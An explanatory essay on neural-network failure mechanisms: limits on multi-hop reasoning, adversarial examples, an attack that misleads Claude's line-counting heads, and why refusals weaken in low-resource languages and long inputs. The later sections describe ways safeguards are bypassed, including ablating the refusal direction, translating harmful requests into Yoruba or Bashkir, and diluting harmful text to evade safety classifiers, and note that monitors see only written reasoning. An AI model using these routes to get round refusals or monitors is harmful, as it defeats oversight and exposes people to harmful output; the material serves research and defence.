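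The models of Yao and colleagues couldn't use pointer doubling in this form. Their questions contain Jennifer's name but not William's, so the network has no position where it could look up William's instructor in advance. The facts are stored in the weights, and the second lookup can't start until the first is finished. The network could instead merge "the instructor of the teacher of" into a single relation before it reaches the name. But the merged relation would have to give an answer for every possible person, and a vector has limited room for that. The proof with Alice and Bob relies on the same limit.

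### When the second lookup comes too late

Larger models that learned their facts from ordinary text can recall each of two facts separately and still fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation, based on tests of six models with 32 to 80 layers. On questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", the models tended to retrieve John Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. If only the early layers hold the fact about Lennon's spouse, a second lookup that starts after those layers can't retrieve it.

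When LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly, the intermediate person or thing became readable from the model's internal values around layer 9 on average. When the model had learned both facts but answered wrongly, this happened around layer 12. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate person or thing became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

Biran and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment. They took an internal value from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer in a new run, and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second chance to use its early layers. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers almost 500 choices, so chance may account for part of the success.

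Later results mostly fit this explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that have learned both facts reliably answer new two-hop questions if the second hop is like those in training, but fail otherwise. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, couldn't combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

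A model probably reaches some correct answers without working through the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined three-hop questions that a Llama 3 model got right. At the last token, the final answer became readable around layer 5 on average, while the two intermediate results became readable only around layers 15 and 18. This order is hard to reconcile with a chain of lookups in successive layers. A model that reaches some answers by another route may not fail where a chain of lookups would.

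### Do models use more layers for longer chains?

An ordinary transformer can't add layers for a harder question, but it might use more of the layers it has. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this with family stories in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to say that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They applied the model's final output step to earlier layers to see at which layer the answer became readable.

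The evidence from pretrained models was limited. In some of the larger ones, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones, while the smaller ones showed little difference. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the right answer in its middle layers for up to half of the ten-hop stories but gave it for only about 10%. It often output a fill-in blank instead of the answer, so at least some of its errors on long chains were failures to output an answer it had already computed.

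Fine-tuning on 1,000 stories produced clearer differences. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories of two to ten hops, the models used more layers for longer stories but lost accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops. When the researchers trained only a small addition to the attention layers, the models kept their accuracy on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had no layers left for longer ones.

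That would explain the drop, but the other models' success is weaker evidence about long chains than it seems. The stories cover only three generations, so longer ones contain more siblings. Adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a 15-hop story may need far fewer than 15 steps.

### Running the same layers again

If a network fails because it runs out of layers, letting it reuse its layers should help. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that run a block of four layers several times in one forward pass, feeding each round's output into the next.

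Running the same layers twice solved the problem of facts in the wrong layers. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions, then asked questions that combined two of those facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to answer them. It could find the intermediate person, but only in its last layers. A four-layer block that ran twice did learn to answer them, with the same amount of computation and half as many layers of weights. In the second round, the network could look up the second fact in the same layers that had been available for the first fact.

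Kohli and colleagues added one hop at a time to the training questions and stopped when the network could no longer reach 95% accuracy. A network trained with eight rounds learned chains of up to 16 hops. It struggled on longer chains when tested with eight rounds, but more rounds extended its range to 24 hops. The weights were the same in both tests, so the network had learned a method that worked on longer chains but needed more rounds to finish. Networks trained with four rounds or fewer gained no such benefit from extra rounds.

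Running too many rounds did harm because the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer rose to a peak and then shrank. Varying the number of rounds during training slowed this decline. On harder questions the peak was lower, so a smaller decline was enough to produce a wrong answer. The method therefore worked only within a range of rounds, and longer chains narrowed that range by raising the minimum and lowering the maximum.

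The networks had seemed to do much better in an earlier version of the experiment, where several trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well on chains of 80. To check, Kohli and colleagues patched internal values from one 60-hop question into another, one at a time. Only patches near the end of the list of relations had much effect. The network was guessing the answer from only the last few relations.

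This shortcut worked because different people could have the same teacher or instructor, so chains that started with different people tended to merge. For example, if each of 200 people has a randomly chosen teacher, only about 126 people are anyone's teacher. After ten random relations, only about 32 people are still possible answers, whoever the chain started with. The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that no two people shared a teacher, or any other relation. Every relation in the chain now affected the answer, and the model no longer succeeded at 80 hops. Its earlier accuracy on longer chains had come from the shortcut, so it was not evidence that the step-by-step method carried over.

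### Writing the steps down

A model can also run through more layers by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "Jennifer's teacher is William", William's name is part of the input to the next forward pass. The second lookup then starts at layer 1 and can use every layer, including those that hold the facts about William. A 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens runs through 1,200 layers in sequence, and each pass can use the text written in earlier passes.

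The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit with $T$ logic gates if it writes $T$ intermediate steps. So in theory, the number of layers doesn't limit how long a problem such a model can solve, as long as it can write enough steps. Current models write long chains of reasoning before answering hard questions, which is why they can solve problems with far more steps than they have layers. But they still have to get each step right and find earlier results in a growing text, so the errors that accumulate in long sums and the loss of focus on long inputs can affect them too.

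Implicit reasoning is still useful to a model that writes out its reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of steps as a model that takes one.

The limit still applies to anything a model must work out in one pass, such as an answer it gives immediately or the next token of its written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. It rated each model by how long a person typically takes on tasks the model gets right half the time. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning, though it still fails on some.

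Safety researchers want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because people who monitor the model can read only what it writes. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this, based on the longest series of computations that doesn't pass through a readable step. A model that writes out its reasoning can solve longer problems without increasing this measure, while repeating the layers increases it because each extra round adds computation but no text.

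## Are adversarial examples errors of an unchanged mechanism?

A network can also fail on an input that looks normal to a person and doesn't exceed its training inputs in length or size. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, no longer recognised the animal. No colour value changed by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

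The two photographs are almost identical and pass through the same weights, but the network may still handle them with different mechanisms. Whether it does depends on why the alteration works, and researchers disagree about that.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

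$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n.$$

Suppose someone wants to lower this score and may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each input then takes $\varepsilon |w_i|$ off the score, so the total change is

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

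where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A classifier with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 answers "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. For the inputs 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.1. Changing each input by 0.02, to 0.48, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.72, lowers the score by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 to −0.06, so the classifier now answers "7".

With four inputs, this works only because the score was already close to zero. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If every weight has size 2, changing each pixel by 0.02 can move the score by 31.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about $0.02 \cdot 2 \cdot \sqrt{784} = 1.1$. So a classifier can tolerate substantial random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern chosen to match its weights.

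Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of normal images wrong. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read digits altered by that much. The mechanism is the same on every reading of the term, because the weights are the same, every pixel still contributes, and the algorithm is still a weighted sum. So for this classifier, adversarial examples are errors of an unchanged mechanism, and the sufficiency claim is false.

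Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum near any given input, partly because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The best evidence is how well a method based on this assumption works. It calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the network's error, then changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. One network for recognising digits got 89.4% of these altered images wrong. After training on altered images as well as normal ones, a larger version got 17.9% wrong.

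*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. The paper reports that normal images and their altered versions lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account, in which the same units are active for both images. A looser version is still possible, because the attack can work if the units that switch don't change the network's overall response very much.

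### Patterns that people can't see

The linear account explains how tiny changes can move the output, but not why the network has weights that respond to them. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, those weights pick up patterns that really do help to classify normal images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robust* if it still does after the worst alteration $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed:

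$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

A pointed ear is a robust feature of cats, while a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ear over the texture.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks only on images like this and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

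| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row's version, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would call normal dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network that reached 43.7% must have learned from patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

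On this account, the network treats an altered image of a dog like any other image. It detects patterns that go with each class, and the attacker has added patterns that go with cats. The mechanism still does what it learned to do, though what it learned is surprising. Shintani's addition network also did what it had learned, since its carry flag gave the right hundreds digit for every sum in its training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many adversarial patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

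Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common those are. An attack that exploits a pattern in the data should also affect other networks trained on the same data. Crawford and colleagues therefore trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. They measured how far each alteration moved the copies' average output, relative to the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. They call an alteration that fools one network but hardly affects the copies an *adversarial bug*.

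Of the successful attacks that changed each colour value by at most 1/255, 64.3% moved the copies by less than a tenth of that unit. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the faintest successful alterations mostly exploit flaws of one particular network, and stronger ones mostly exploit patterns in the data. The researchers also deliberately made alterations that didn't affect the copies. New networks trained on these altered images reached 11.3% accuracy on normal images when the training labels were random and 7.8% when they were fixed, no better than guessing. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the right answer about 86% of the time for these alterations, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. The network didn't learn such errors from anything in the data, so "it does what it learned" describes them poorly.

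### Features that share directions

A third explanation is based on how networks seem to store features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space with 500 dimensions can fit at most 500 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are almost at right angles. In *superposition*, a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions.

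The cost is that features interfere with each other. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is usually small because only a few features are present in a normal image. But suppose 50 other features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1, and an attacker raises the strength of each by 0.2. Together they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat whose feature has a strength of 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with overlaps between features in place of weights.

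*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks whose task was to pick which of several classes had the most evidence. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features didn't need to overlap, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With a third as many dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and a random direction gives about 0).

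The account also explains why an alteration made for one network often fools another. Between separately trained networks, 98% of attacks carried over when the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, compared with only 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

In another set of small networks, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that training on altered inputs reduced superposition. They could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could break ResNet18's activations down into separate features. The second network did this better for versions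 of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.

The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. That lower correlation reflects only overlaps between classes at the output, so features in earlier layers may still interfere.

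Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a small network 30 strong features, to represent robust ones, and 70 weak features, to represent non-robust ones. After training on altered inputs, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so fewer features had to share the same space. But the set-up made this result likely. The weak features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones, and by a rough calculation from his settings, the attack could change the input by about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. The network lost very little by dropping features that the attacker could overwrite so easily.

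If superposition causes adversarial examples, the mechanism is only partly unchanged. The network still computes its "cat" output with the same weights and formula, but the attack activates features in combinations that normal images never produce, so some of the active components are different.

### Do altered images use the same components?

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) compared the connections that a network relies on when it classifies altered and normal images. For each image, they started at the output for the predicted class and kept the smallest set of incoming connections that supplied a fixed share of that output's value. They repeated this for the neurons those connections came from, and so on back to the first layer. They then merged the results for all the correctly classified training images of a class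 to get the usual path for that class.

In LeNet, a small network that classifies digits, almost every normal test image used only connections in the usual path for its class, whereas most altered images used some connections outside the path for the class the network predicted. So when the network classifies an altered 3 as a 7, it often relies partly on connections that real 7s don't use. Qiu and colleagues found a similar difference in AlexNet, a larger classifier.

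*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes an altered photograph of a plane that a network classified as a car. The neurons that normally detect a plane's wheels did not detect them. Another neuron, inactive on the original photograph, responded to the plane's wheel as if it belonged to a car.

Some attacks change the number of active features much more than others. Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features in the last stage of ResNet18 for normal images. A one-step attack raised the average only to 128, while a stronger attack that adjusts the image over many steps raised it to 351.

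A network can't give two different answers without some of its internal values changing, so an altered image that changes the answer must differ internally from the original. Comparing the altered image with real images of the class that the network names is therefore more informative. This comparison shows the network reaching a familiar answer by an unusual path, which ARC's alarm is supposed to detect, and Qiu and colleagues used it to detect altered images. But some altered images stayed within the usual path, and an alarm that checked only the path would miss those.

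### A line count that starts in the wrong place

In the image studies, the attacks came before the explanations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) instead began by studying how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and court rulings, and then used what they had learned to mislead it. To start a new line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of tokens whose lengths are not given.

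Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters so far in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline that ended the previous line. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the amount of attention on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for long or short tokens. Different heads cover different parts of the line, and their outputs add up to a more accurate count than any single head's.

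Later heads compare the count with the length of earlier lines. They transform both so that the query matches the key best when the line is nearly full, with the count slightly below the line width. Several of these heads, each tuned to a different distance from the end, together estimate how many characters remain. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it would write next.

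One test passage had lines of up to 50 characters. The last line had reached 42, leaving eight, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten. The model predicted a new line with probability 0.79. When the researchers patched in the values for other counts, the prediction changed accordingly, so the model was using the count.

The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In listings of changes to computer code, the symbol @@ is a delimiter, and the count may need to start there instead of at the newline. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended to @@ instead. So the researchers inserted @@ into the passage about aluminum, keeping the line the same length. The heads attended to @@ as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Inserting @@ also misled the model when they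 asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

Gurnee and colleagues tried inserting 180 pairs of characters, and with most of them a new line remained the most likely continuation. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, such as >> and }}. In general, the more a pair drew the attention of the counting heads, the more the probability of a new line fell. This is a correlation, and a more direct test would be to force the heads' attention back to the newline and see whether the right prediction returned.

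If the researchers' interpretation is right, in both kinds of text the heads count from whatever seems to mark the start of the line. That gives a useful count in a code listing and a wrong one in a sentence about aluminum. Someone who had studied the heads only on ordinary prose could have described them as counting from the last newline, and every example would have fitted. But they could not have predicted from that description that @@ would cause an error. The researchers found the better description only by watching the same heads on a different kind of text.

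## Why do refusals fail in long inputs and unfamiliar languages?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In many of these models, refusal depends largely on one fairly simple internal signal, which works in much the same way in English, Thai and German. Yet the same models refuse less often in some languages and when a request comes with a long document. One possible reason is that the signal gets weaker in these cases, while the part of the network that turns it into a refusal stays the same.

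### One direction in the residual stream

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the signal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To find it, researchers average the residual stream over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is the *refusal direction*. How much of it a new input $x$ contains is given by the projection

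$$s(x) = \hat{r} \cdot h(x),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1 and $h(x)$ is the residual stream for that input. Models mostly stopped refusing when this component was missing, and refused more when the researchers added to it. So the direction affects refusal and doesn't just accompany it.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request that a model should refuse, and breaks these directions into finer features. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, by an amount that depended on the model family. The part specific to each direction changed the reason given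 for refusing. In models that write out their reasoning, the decision to refuse may form during that writing, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes a direction from the written reasoning as well as one from the prompt.

### The same direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows the results for six of the languages.

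| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

A refusal direction computed in one language also controlled refusal in the others. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language, and removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

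The direction for each language was computed after leaving out harmful requests that the model didn't tend to refuse. Parallel directions therefore show that refusals look alike inside the model across languages when they happen, but not that the model will refuse a harmful request in Korean.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how poorly the models separate harmful from harmless requests outside English. They measured this with the Silhouette score. If a request lies at an average distance $a$ from requests of its own kind and $b$ from requests of the other kind, its score is

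$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Llama averaged 0.50 in English, but only 0.22 to 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the harmless ones and the refused ones. Shifting the internal values of these requests towards those of refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

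The shift is better evidence than the scores. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba score by how tightly its harmful requests cluster. A more basic problem is that the score compares the harmful and harmless groups only with each other. Whether the model refuses depends on where the harmful group lies relative to the point where refusal begins, and two well-separated groups can both lie on the side where the model complies.

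### A shared threshold and a weaker signal

Suppose that a model refuses whenever

$$s(x) > \theta,$$

with the same direction and the same threshold $\theta$ in every language. Real models are probably less clear-cut, but some tools built on the refusal direction use a rule like this. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for replacing flat refusals with safer alternatives, averages the match between an input and the refusal direction over all layers and steps in only if the average is above zero.

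The numbers in the following table are invented. The threshold is 5, and the projections in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column shows the effect of adding 3 to every projection.

| Invented example | Average projection | Refused | Refused after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 8 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Harmful, language B | 5.75 | 69% | 99% |
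| Harmful, language C | 3.5 | 16% | 84% |
| Harmless, any language | 1 | 0.4% | 25% |

This model would reproduce most of what Wang and colleagues found. The direction is the same in all three languages, so setting the projection to zero would end refusals in all of them. Adding to the projection raises the refusal rate in every language, but harmful requests in language C still get the fewest refusals because the signal starts lowest there. Developers can't simply add a large constant, because the model would then refuse a quarter of harmless requests, as the last row shows.

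Someone could therefore correctly establish that Llama refuses Korean requests with the same mechanism as English ones and still be badly wrong about how often it refuses them. Like any other mechanism, the threshold works as intended only within a certain range, in this case when the model represents an input's harmfulness with a large enough number.

### Bashkir and Tajik

The shared threshold explains less in languages with very little training text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian has the most resources for language technology of the three, and the other two are in the second-lowest of six resource classes.

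| Language | Complied | Complied after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Bashkir and Tajik evidently share part of the mechanism with English. Removing the English direction reduced refusals from 12.1% to 2.3% of harmful requests in Bashkir and from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik, so most of the few refusals in these languages depend on it too. Adding the direction had only a partial effect, which also fits the invented example, where a fixed increase isn't enough for a signal that starts far below the threshold.

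Other results fit less well. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The English direction best matched the Bashkir one in layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik one in layers 20 to 25. A refusal-related signal therefore exists in both languages, but at a different depth. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests also had no reliable effect on refusal, even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply less in Bashkir, the opposite of what should happen if it carried the refusal signal.

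Ivanova tested only one model and used machine-translated requests. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and warns that a translated request may not be as harmful as the original. Some of the weak signal may come from requests that lost their meaning in translation.

### Long documents

Most of the evidence on long inputs concerns what models answer. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 documents on sensitive subjects, averaging 5,424 words, and wrote an instruction for each that might lead a model to respond unsafely. All 16 models they tested were less safe with the documents than without them.

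| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

These models are from 2024, and the scoring exaggerates the drop. Lu and colleagues tested each instruction twice, once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. A model that is safe 89.9% of the time would pass two independent trials 80.8% of the time, so requiring two safe answers could account for much of Claude's drop. Llama's drop is too large to explain this way, since two trials at 74.2% would still give 55%.

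Length was only one of the causes. In a test on four models, Lu and colleagues kept the length constant and changed the document's content. Documents related to the instruction reduced safety the most, while unrelated documents and random words both had a similarly small effect. They also varied the length, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, a pattern that attention spreading over a growing input does not easily explain. A relevant document may give a model material for an unsafe answer it would not otherwise have produced.

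Refusals can also become more frequent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew. In some models, they rose significantly after a certain amount of padding. A refusal signal that only weakened with length would not produce this rise, and the paper suggests that something other than safety training may have triggered these refusals.

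### What happens to the signal inside

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) directly measured the refusal signal in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B when inputs were compressed. It used ICAE, which compresses a text into a short series of vectors that the chat model takes in place of the text. It trained a probe on uncompressed inputs to find the direction that best predicts refusal. Harmful requests that the models normally refused had strongly positive projections onto this direction in every layer. After compression, the projections of harmful requests were, in most layers, close to those of requests the models don't refuse.

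As in the invented example, the direction is the same but the value along it is smaller. This could be because the compressed vectors lost the harmful content, or because they encode it in a form that the probe, trained on ordinary text, can't detect. Compression also shortens the input, so the result is not evidence for or against dispersion.

The best internal measurements of the effect of length come from safety classifiers, separate models that label a text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed labelled passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As the combined text grew from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the average share of harmful texts that 15 classifiers flagged fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. The share of safe texts they labelled safe hardly changed.

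To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the harmful passage was repeated to fill the same lengths in a second test. Detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss in the first test therefore came from the harmless text around the passage, and a smaller part came from length alone.

The researchers then examined the internals of six of the classifiers at the token position where each one produces its label. As the text grew, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. The margin of the "unsafe" logit over the "safe" logit also shrank by much of its size, and in several classifiers the "unsafe" logit was often the lower of the two. Neither change occurred with repeated passages. After the researchers controlled for length, attention still correlated with this margin (0.65), and the margin correlated with detection (0.83).

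Interventions partly support this account. Restricting a classifier's attention to the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying selected heads' attention to the passage by eight raised detection by only 6.4 points, and the same change to random heads did not help. So the weaker attention in those heads explains some of the loss, but probably not most of it.

Chen and colleagues repaired much of the damage without retraining the classifiers. The F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful texts and false alarms, rose from 64.9 to 76.4 when they lowered the softmax temperature in selected attention heads, and to 82.0 when they split the text into short pieces and checked each separately. The classifiers still had the ability to recognise the harmful passages, but the long text prevented its use.

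Chat models may stop refusing for the same reason, but this is an inference by analogy. A chat model's refusal also depends on attention heads that bring information about the request to the position where the answer begins, and dispersion limits how much weight any token can keep. However, a classifier has to search the whole text for anything harmful, whereas a user's instruction to a chat model is usually at the beginning or end, where it may be easier to find. To confirm the analogy, researchers would have to measure attention to the request, the projection on the refusal direction and the refusal rate in the same chat model at many input lengths.

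### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than its predecessors did. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model answered single harmful requests harmlessly at a high rate. In conversations of several turns, Anthropic found it about as safe as Opus 4.8, although some answers on reducing the harm of risky behaviour were longer and more detailed than the company wanted. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the conversation, made Opus 5 safer in both kinds of test.

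OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise has a section on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards over several turns. Its chapters on model safety and robustness have no section on languages.

A conversation of several turns can still be short. Ten brief messages may contain fewer words than a single document in *LongSafety*, so a good result on such conversations is weak evidence about a request accompanied by 100,000 words of text. Results in one language are also weak evidence about other languages. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on harmful requests, but the tests were only in English. The open models in the study by Wang and colleagues also did well in English, and those results would have been a poor guide to their behaviour in Yoruba.

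### A weak signal or too little training?

A rival explanation is that developers did too little safety training on these inputs. If nearly all the examples of refusal were short and in English, a model may never have learned to refuse a request in Tajik or one attached to a long report. This would explain why *LongSafety* found that a model's safety on short requests poorly predicted its safety with documents. For example, Llama 3.1 8B ranked second of eight open models for safety without documents and seventh with them.

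The two explanations can both be true, because too little training could be why the signal is weak. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and that they must recognise harmfulness before they can trigger refusal. Researchers could therefore help tell the explanations apart by probing for both in Bashkir. If harmfulness were easy to read from the internal values but the refusal projection were still low, the model would lack the link between them, which safety training is supposed to create. If neither were readable, the model probably wouldn't understand the request well enough, and it would need more Bashkir text of every kind.

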